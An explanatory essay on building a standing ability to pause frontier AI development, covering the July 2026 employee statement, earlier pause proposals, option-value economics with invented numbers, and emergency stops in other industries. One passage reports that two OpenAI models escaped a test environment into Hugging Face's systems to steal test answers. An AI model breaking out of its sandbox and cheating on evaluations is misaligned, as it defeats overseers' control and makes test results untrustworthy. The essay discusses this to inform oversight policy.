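# Building the Ability to Pause Frontier AI Without Deciding to Pause

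## What a pause option is and how it differs from a pause

A pause option is a standing ability to slow or stop the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Pausing is a separate decision, made by someone with the authority to use that ability. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the companies that build these systems asked for such an option without asking anyone to slow down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), requested that the US government help build tools for slowing AI development across companies and countries together.

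### The July 2026 statement

According to the signatories, the companies at the frontier think AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Nobody can say with confidence how much faster AI would then improve, they write, but capabilities might outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society "may need the option to buy time". Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. So the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of development, which may mean slowing it without stopping it.

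A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of data and practice tasks and adjust the numbers slightly after each round to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or to write the company's own code. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

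People who want to slow AI are interested in compute because compute is physical. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, and that the chip supply chain is concentrated. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They also warn that better algorithms may reduce the compute a dangerous system needs.

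Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applied only to product launches would not have covered that prototype.

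"Automated AI development" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for the far end of that process, where a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it was not there yet. It also reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, while people still chose which problems to work on. AI agents that do research run on inference, so a company could be moving quickly towards its next model in a week when it has no large training run, and a limit on training runs alone might not cover that work.

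The signatories did not say what tool they wanted, who should hold it or what event would call for its use, and Nolan found the wording careful and "slightly vague". The fullest criticism appears in a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Tim Fist complained there that lawmakers get neither a description of the interventions nor conclusive evidence of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI went through the text clause by clause and argued that "emerging risks" could mean models escaping from test environments to one reader and machines replacing humanity to another. He wanted a sentence about "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's sentence but still defended the weaker one, because many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

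### Who signed, and what they meant

The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on launch day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The entries include 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) noted that the count had reached 1,324 by early August.

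The signatures are weak evidence of what the workforce as a whole thinks. Andrew Trask compared them with LinkedIn headcounts and calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, in figures that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. The seniority of the signatories and the companies' own conduct are more significant. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was not a staff revolt, because management at two of the leading developers wanted the same thing, or was at least willing to endorse it.

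Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development, but thought it negligent not to have "a plan for *how* we will do it". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, reasoned that a coordinated change of pace may prove necessary and would be hard to arrange without preparation, so "ensuring there's the *option* is obviously good". Neither statement commits its author to a view on whether AI is moving too fast today.

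Other signatories do hold such views, and their views conflict. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive, which is close to a decision to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Signatories disagree just as widely about the underlying danger. In a second commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, while Ball expects things to go "extraordinarily well" with even moderate prudence. People who disagree this much could not have signed a common call to pause, but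 they could sign a request for the ability to pause.

However, they may not have the same means in mind. Ball said in August that he and most of the signatories he knows would want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, pacing the frontier means capping an acceleration that has not happened yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, wants the world to be able to impose an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban at short notice, and a mechanism that is good enough for Ball's slowdown might be useless for that.

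Some responses to the statement missed this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, presented the statement as a plea to slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders described it as a call for "a pause button" in a letter to the heads of three AI companies, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, and demanded that they pause at once. Pachocki himself went further than the statement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

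### From the 2023 letter to the Off Switch

Three years earlier, the best-known open letter on the subject had asked for an actual pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, eventually listed 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

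That letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not mean to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It said a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. It considered the total computation used in training a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model would be.

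The letter called for a pause without the tools to carry one out. Its signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not say how anyone would verify it, as Kahn (2023) observed in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought the idea terrible, objected among other things that nobody could realistically carry it out without government enforcement. The signatories did ask for new regulators and for the tracking of large pools of compute, but they wanted developers and policymakers to build these during the pause. The institute conceded in its FAQs that this work would take longer than six months. The 2026 signatories instead want the tools built first, and a decision about pausing later if one is needed.

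An intermediate idea was to make the pause conditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal addressed to frontier developers, notes that the calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It examines how developers could agree to pause if one of them discovered such capabilities in a model. This approach adds a trigger, the event or measurement that starts a pause, and defers the decision to pause until the trigger occurs.

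In their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher explicitly ask for an option to pause. They favour a Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades, but they judged that the political will for one did not exist. They therefore made a smaller request, that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option the Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide, if and when a legitimate authority deems it necessary. They argue that building it does not entail shutting anything down now, and that people can support it without accepting a particular estimate of the risk. It could also have levels, with halts that differ in length or in the activities they cover.

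The name "off-switch" has caused trouble. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and that an off-switch need not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Some suspicion that the switch is a step toward a halt is fair, since Barnett and Scher say openly that they want the switch because they expect to want the Halt. Their motive does not refute the argument for building it, which people who hope never to halt AI development can also accept, but it does affect the design. A switch meant to sustain a halt for decades needs far more surveillance of chips and research than one meant for a delay of a few months.

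In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who had no such commitment to a halt, argued for a version of the idea that he called "building the brakes". He wanted the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, and he later signed the July statement. He thinks the case for having the brakes is quite strong, but he sees risks in using them because international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. He allows that these risks might outweigh the benefits of the restraint actually on offer, even while serious danger remains.

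Anthropic took up the idea as a company that June, writing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It went beyond supporting the option, saying it expects to slow down or pause if systems for checking on others existed and other developers near the frontier did the same. OpenAI backed an international oversight body later that month, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported, and the employees' statement followed within weeks.

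### The parts of a pause option

Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Participants must also be able to verify that the others have stopped. A pause option has these four parts and a fifth, which is what slows down. The proposals so far cover these parts very unevenly.

| Part | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Barnett and Scher, 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
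|---|---|---|---|
| A way to notice danger | None; the pause was to start at once | Capability tests, monitoring and forecasts, with the threshold left open | Not stated |
| Someone entitled to decide | The labs, then governments | A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states | Not stated |
| Something that can be slowed | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Dangerous development and deployment of all kinds | Automated AI development at the frontier |
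| A way to check compliance | "Verifiable", with no method | Monitoring of chips, then inspectors or a search of the logs | Still to be developed |
| A way to restart | A minimum of six months, with shared safety protocols to write meanwhile | Justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk | Not stated |

The Hugging Face breach suggests that noticing danger can be hard. By Nolan's account, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing. If a developer can be the last to learn what its models have done, a pause option that relies on developers to raise the alarm can fail. Barnett and Scher add that the judgement has to anticipate danger, because pausing too late is worthless, though false alarms also do harm.

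Someone must then have the right to act on the warning. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which legal powers. The order must also specify which chips, training runs or research agents it covers. Without that, an order to "slow down" is meaningless, even though engineers can propose many technical ways to halt AI.

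Checking compliance may be the hardest part of a pause option to build. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many innocent uses. The incentive to cheat is also very strong, since anyone who keeps training in secret while the others stop could take the lead.

Restarting gets the least attention of the five. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer restraint that is applied again at each new level of capability, with a real procedure for approving the next step. He expects governments and companies to be less willing to adopt a scheme without such a procedure, and at least one signatory of the July statement shares that concern. In a message quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed but promised to fight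 any pause that lasts forever and any system of "endless unachievable gates".

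## Why an option can be worth having even if a pause is not

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s while thinking about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that in certain important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental costs lowers the net benefit of going ahead, and that good policy will then usually restrict the activity to some extent. Claude Henry published a matching result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

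### How waiting comes to have a value

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) reduces the argument to one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now, later or never, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but everyone will know by the start of the second period.

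One way to decide is to replace the unknown future benefits with their averages and choose whichever average is higher. Fisher concedes that this may seem irrational and that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it. The alternative is to wait, learn the benefits and then choose. Let B(0,θ) be the second-period benefit of preserved land and B(1,θ) that of developed land, where θ is whatever is still unknown. An owner who waits can expect E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}], the average of the better outcome in each case. An analyst who uses averages counts only max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}, the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

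Suppose preserved land yields nothing and development will either gain 10 or lose 10, with equal odds. An owner who waits to learn which will build only in the good case, and can expect to gain 5. An analyst who considers only the average return from development, which is zero, sees no reason to keep the choice open. The expected gain from waiting does not depend on the owner being averse to risk.

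Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm is considering building a factory whose cost it can never recover, and the price of the product will soon rise or fall and stay there. If the firm waits, it can choose to build only if the price rises. It holds something like a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher shows that the land problem and the factory problem are formally the same. He also explains that the ability to postpone and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because of the other.

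### When an option is worth nothing

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this kind of value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Uncertainty about AI is easy to accept, but the other two conditions need closer examination, as does how much time would be left to act on what people learn.

Sunstein (2010) complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined, since time only runs forwards and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Option value depends on whether a step removes choices that people would otherwise have had. Releasing an open-weight model does this, because anyone can download a copy that no one can then recall. Losing control of a highly capable AI system presumably would too.

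But policies can also be hard to undo. Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, considers both the irreversible damage that a policy would prevent and the money it spends that cannot be recovered. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds political inflexibility to these sunk costs and reports that together they often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Option value can therefore count against a pause as well as for one, because a pause that governments find hard to lift, or that loses a country a lead it cannot regain, also closes off choices. This is a reason to prefer a pause option to an immediate pause, at least while the danger is in doubt.

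Whether a pause is worthwhile depends just as much on how people learn about AI. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time, from learning by doing, where it improves as the technology is scaled up. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. (They wrote this a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.) If people learn mostly by doing, an early pause cuts off most of that learning, while an unused option to pause lets it continue.

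An option to pause can also lose its value when the only way to learn more is to go ahead. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier assumes that only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and finds that the case for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. A pause option would not help if the first clear evidence that an AI system is uncontrollable is that it has escaped control.

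Even good evidence may arrive too late to use. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the level of the technology can rise but never fall, so a developer who goes slowly now can still stop at a safer level later. A mechanism for pausing does not by itself preserve that ability if development runs at full speed until the warning comes. They favour an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that this limit gives society the best worst-case result even when the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The proof assumes that the regulator can already enforce the cap, but proponents of a pause option want that ability built.

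The ability to pause must also be real. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an analysis of how firms adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every sequence of decisions contains an option. The holder needs a credible right, a limit on how much can go wrong and a meaningful decision to make later. A statute that doesn't specify who can order a pause gives nobody that right. A regulator also doesn't have much of an option if everyone knows that commercial pressure would keep it from ever acting.

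### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how people with very different views of the danger could want the same option. All its numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary because only their relative sizes matter.

Let p be the chance that a pause proves necessary. If it does, a pause averts a loss L of 1,000. Any pause costs C = 50, in delayed benefits and disrupted work, and building the ability to pause costs K = 2. The people in charge have a chance d = 0.6 of noticing the danger in time to act. If no pause is necessary, there is still a chance f = 0.05 of needless use, meaning a pause ordered through error or abuse. Compared with doing nothing:

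Value of the option = p·d·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C − K

Value of pausing now = p·L − C − K

The option gains L − C only when the danger is real and somebody notices it. It loses C in a false alarm, and it costs K in every case. Pausing now averts the loss L whenever the danger is real, even if nobody notices it, but always costs C. It also costs K, because a pause requires the means to carry it out.

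| Chance that a pause proves necessary (p) | Value of the option | Value of pausing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −2 | −47 |
| 2% | +7 | −32 |
| 10% | +53 | +48 |
| 40% | +225 | +348 |

Someone who puts the chance at 2% would think that pausing today is a bad mistake. Someone who puts it at 40% would want to pause today but, like Barnett and Scher, would settle for the option if a pause is not available. Both would spend the 2 on building the ability to pause, and would disagree only about whether to use it immediately.

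Building the option is the best of the three choices when p is between about 0.8% and about 11%. Below that range, doing nothing is best, and above it, pausing now is best. Once p exceeds 5.2%, pausing now is also better than doing nothing.

The 11% threshold depends heavily on the quality of the warning. Pausing now is better at high p because it also covers the 40% of real dangers that nobody notices in time. If d rises to 0.9, the threshold moves from 11% to 33%. If the warning never missed a danger and never gave a false alarm, the option would be better than an immediate pause at every p below 1. People who are worried about AI but reluctant to stop it therefore have a strong interest in better capability tests and monitoring.

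The result is the opposite if the alarm is no better than chance, meaning that it sounds equally often whether or not the danger is real. Then d = f, and the option formula becomes d·(p·L − C) − K. At p = 2% the bracketed term is −30, so the option has negative value however often the alarm sounds. For the person who puts the danger at 2%, all of the option's value comes from learning something before deciding, as in Fisher's account of the land.

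### Where the agreement breaks

At p = 2% the option is worth only 7, so fairly small changes can make it worthless. This happens if f rises above about 19%, if d falls below about 23%, or if building the ability costs about 9 instead of 2. The higher cost is easy to imagine, since a system for checking on data centres around the world could cost far more than one company's internal plan. Whether having the ability makes needless use more likely is a separate question, but it matters a good deal for a sceptic.

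Almost none of this matters to the person at 40%, who fears a missed warning. The option would keep a large positive value even if it led to a pause in every case where none was needed. It would become worthless only if the chance of noticing danger fell to about 1%.

These two could therefore agree to build the option and understand each other's reasoning, but still disagree about how sensitive its trigger should be. Suppose a more sensitive trigger would raise the chance of catching a real danger from 60% to 90%, but also raise the chance of needless use from 5% to 25%. The option's value would then rise from 225 to more than 330 for the person at 40%, but fall from 7 to about 3 for the person at 2%.

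The example also assumes that the loss is only 20 times the cost of a pause, and much of the agreement depends on that ratio. If L is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the person at 2% would rather pause now (a value of +148) than hold the option (+115). Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will probably think even 10,000 is far too low, and may consider the option a poor substitute for a pause even at a probability of loss that most people would call small.

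Carlsmith compares the harm from delay with the harm from an AI catastrophe. Delay does harm even if coordination is perfect, because safe superintelligence might have prevented deaths and disasters that happen in the meantime. He uses background risks of about 0.75% a year for the death of a living person and about 0.1% a year for a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI. On those figures, a year of delay does between a 1,000th and a 130th as much harm as the AI catastrophe would, leaving aside ordinary economic losses. He concludes that further delay is worth it if it cuts the danger by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, which he thinks is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years. The case for pausing is therefore stronger on his numbers than in the example. But he also criticises advocates who talk as if restraint were worth it at a risk of 1% or less, regardless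 of how fast safety is improving.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume that a pause works and averts the whole loss. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* why it might not. Extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to develop better protections, and nobody has measured how productive their research is. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of operating the current one. A pause suspends only the first. If a company spent the pause serving customers and did no safety research, it would add months of exposure to its existing models and then face the same dangerous steps as before.

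How much the time could help is very uncertain, but Gan illustrates the range with a scenario that borrows its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A developer that puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development can cut this to 8% if the research is productive enough. Limiting the monthly risk to about 1% in this scenario while delaying progress by no more than a year requires safety research to be at least 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. If it is less productive than that, no rule can meet both limits.

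In the invented example, when p = 2%, the option is worth having only if a pause would avert at least 42% of the loss. A pause could avert less than that if the research done during it was unproductive or if a rival never stopped. Either problem would also weaken the case for pausing now, so neither is a reason to choose the option over an immediate pause, or the reverse.

Moral hazard, or taking more risk because a protection exists, is a problem for the option in particular. The formula treats p as fixed, but p may depend on whether the option exists. Developers might push ahead faster if they believed that someone could always stop them in time, and governments might put off other precautions. In the example, the option would do more harm than good if having it raised the chance of danger from 2% to more than about 3.6%. An increase that small would be very hard to detect, since people's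 estimates of p differ by more than a factor of ten.

The dispute over how far the theory extends also matters for pacing. The original results hold for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to develop the land. A complete pause is such a choice, but pacing is a matter of degree. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) describe a literature in which the prospect of learning more does not always justify holding back when the decision is one of degree. They argue that the irreversibility effect still holds in most such cases and that the real exceptions are rather special. Even so, the theory gives stronger support for keeping the ability to stop than for any particular speed.

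## Emergency stops in other industries

Factories, nuclear power stations and stock exchanges have had emergency stops for decades. Their experience gives some idea of how often alarms are false and how much a needless stop costs, both of which were assumptions in the invented example above. Four of these devices differ in nearly every aspect of their design.

| | Machine emergency stop | Reactor shutdown | US market-wide trading halt | Toyota's cord |
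|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the process | Anyone who can reach the button | Automatic sensors, or operators by hand | Nobody; the halt is automatic | Any worker on the line |
| What sets off the stop | A person sees danger | A measurement passes its limit | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20% in a day | A worker sees a problem |
| What keeps running | Brakes, clamps, fire suppression | Cooling | Communication between exchanges | The line, for up to a minute or so |
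| How often it is used | No general count | Less than once a year per US reactor, unplanned | On five days from 1988 to 2020 | Many times a shift |
| How work resumes | Manual reset, then a separate start | Review of the cause, then a restart by operators | Auctions after 15 minutes | A team leader clears the problem |

### Machines

*Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 13850, is the international standard for the red emergency stop buttons on industrial machinery. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, whatever the machine is doing. The designer must also make sure that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to wonder whether stopping the machine will make things worse.

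The designer therefore has to think about the consequences in advance. One choice is between what ISO calls category 0 and category 1 stops. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has slowed to a halt under control. A heavy spinning drum might turn for minutes after its power is cut, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. Some equipment must also stay on throughout. A magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine cuts it, could let the piece fly if it lost power. The stop must not interfere with fire suppression or with freeing a trapped person.

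One button normally stops the whole machine, but designers may divide linked machinery into sections with separate buttons if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

Once someone has pressed the emergency stop button, the machine stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine; that takes a separate command. The instructions must also call for an inspection before the reset. This prevents a common kind of accident, in which one person releases the button while another still has an arm in the machine.

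The standard gives no rate for needless stops. It requires protection against accidental presses, such as a shroud around the button, but people told to press without weighing the consequences will sometimes stop the machine needlessly. The standard limits moral hazard by forbidding manufacturers from substituting the button for guards or other safety measures. It also exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

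### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's emergency stop, called a scram or trip, pushes or drops control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can order one by hand, but instruments usually trigger it first. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a US design with four identical channels, each taking ten to sixteen kinds of measurement. When enough channels detect a problem, the system cuts power to the electromagnets that hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall. A power failure also releases the rods, so it shuts the reactor down rather than disabling the emergency stop.

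The channels vote because a single sensor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that multiple sensors let workers test the system while the reactor runs, and prevent one broken part from shutting down a healthy plant. Hitachi, which builds reactors, requires two out of four modules to agree. Each vote covers one kind of danger. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, lists several conditions, any one of which is enough to shut the reactor down.

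Suppose, to illustrate how much voting helps, that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of four sensors could stop the reactor, the system would almost never miss a danger, but the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 4%. If two must agree, the chance of a miss is about 4 in a million and the chance of a false alarm is about 6 in 10,000. Both are far lower than with a single sensor, whereas the more sensitive trigger in the earlier example caught more real dangers only by causing more needless pauses. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and a flood or a shared design error can make all four fail at once.

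In the early 1980s, the average US reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year, and it now has fewer than one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts them per 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months, and increases oversight of any plant that has more than three. These figures overstate the number of misfires, because many unplanned shutdowns are correct responses to real faults.

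A nuclear reactor is not yet safe when its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay and give off heat. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6% of what the reactor produced at full power. In a reactor that produces 2,400 megawatts of heat, that is more than 140 megawatts, which pumps must carry away. Hitachi therefore lists stopping, cooling and containing as separate steps.

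When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power, so diesel generators started up to power the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The fuel in all three reactors melted within days. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but most were in places the same wave could reach.

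An emergency stop can also fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts that engineers once believed a scram would leave the reactor safe after any disturbance. On 28 June 1980, workers at Browns Ferry in Alabama ordered a routine scram that should have taken about five seconds. Instead, 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods did not go in fully, and the operators needed several more attempts and about a quarter of an hour to insert them all. Manufacturers and utilities had strongly opposed the NRC staff's proposals for dealing with such failures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*.

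Three years later, the automatic stop failed at Salem in New Jersey when both circuit breakers that cut power to the rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand less than a minute later. Investigators discovered that the same breakers had failed three days earlier, unnoticed because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. The NRC then required plants to show how they establish the cause of a shutdown before restarting.

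A single reactor can often restart within days of a false alarm, but restarting Japan's nuclear industry after Fukushima took much longer. The country's other reactors closed one by one for inspection, and their operators struggled to get permission to reopen them. No reactor in Japan ran between September 2013 and August 2015, although most had suffered no accident.

### Stock markets

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded the following year with circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a steep fall. Today's halts depend on how far the S&P 500, a broader index, has fallen from its previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, but neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until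 the next day.

The index crossed the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A group of exchanges and regulators, advised by large trading firms, reviewed those days in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were also less volatile after trading resumed. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. However, it could not observe how the market would have behaved on those days without halts, and many of its members ran the system they were judging.

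Even this well-rehearsed stop did not take effect on every exchange at once. CME, the main exchange for futures (contracts to trade at a later date), did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. During those delays, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts began.

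Restarting trading took as much planning as stopping it. Each stock reopens through an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. CME now reopens its futures five minutes before stocks resume trading, to give traders an idea of where prices are heading. The exchanges test the system four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, they found they had different plans for opening the morning after a day-long closure, and they agreed on a common procedure the following March.

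Finding the right thresholds took decades. The original thresholds were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow, equal to about 12% and 19% in 1988. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage, and even after the exchanges raised the numbers in 1997, the thresholds were only 5.4% and 8.5%. On 27 October 1997 the system halted trading after a fall of 4.5%, then closed the market for the day at about 7%. According to Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, that was the only day before 2020 on which the system halted trading. Regulators judged the stop unnecessary, because the market had fallen as far on 11 previous days since 1945 and there was little sign that buyers had run out. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30%. After the Dow fell about 9% in minutes in May 2010 without triggering a halt, the exchanges lowered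 the thresholds to today's levels.

South Korea's circuit breaker shows how a threshold can become outdated when the market changes. It stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8%, with further stages at 15% and 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, it stopped trading for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). The first US threshold is lower, but a fall in AI stocks that month took the S&P 500 down only 3.7% (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026).

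Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes when futures move 5%. In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) counted 49 on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. The rules date from 2001, before high-speed trading became common. Im adds that sidecars are triggered whether the market faces a real threat or only a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers.

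These were not obviously false alarms, since prices were falling. But *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that on two days in July a sidecar failed to stop the slide and a full circuit breaker followed. The US abolished its own sidecar in 1999. Hong Kong's mechanism is closer to pacing than to a pause. When the price of a major share moves too far in five minutes, trading continues for the next five minutes within a limited price range.

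### The magnet effect

A trading halt can make a fall in prices worse if traders expect it and rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold for a halt seems to pull prices towards it.

The best-known example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the market hit both thresholds. On 7 January it hit 5% within 15 minutes of opening, reopened, and reached 7% about two minutes later. The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

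That sequence looks like a rush to sell before the halt, but the market was already falling for other reasons and might have reached 7% anyway. A mathematical model can separate the two explanations. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker and, as MIT Sloan explains, compares it with the same market without one. In the model, as prices approach the threshold, trading surges and volatility rises sharply, which makes a halt more likely. The breaker also generally lowers prices. The researchers report that real market data support these predictions.

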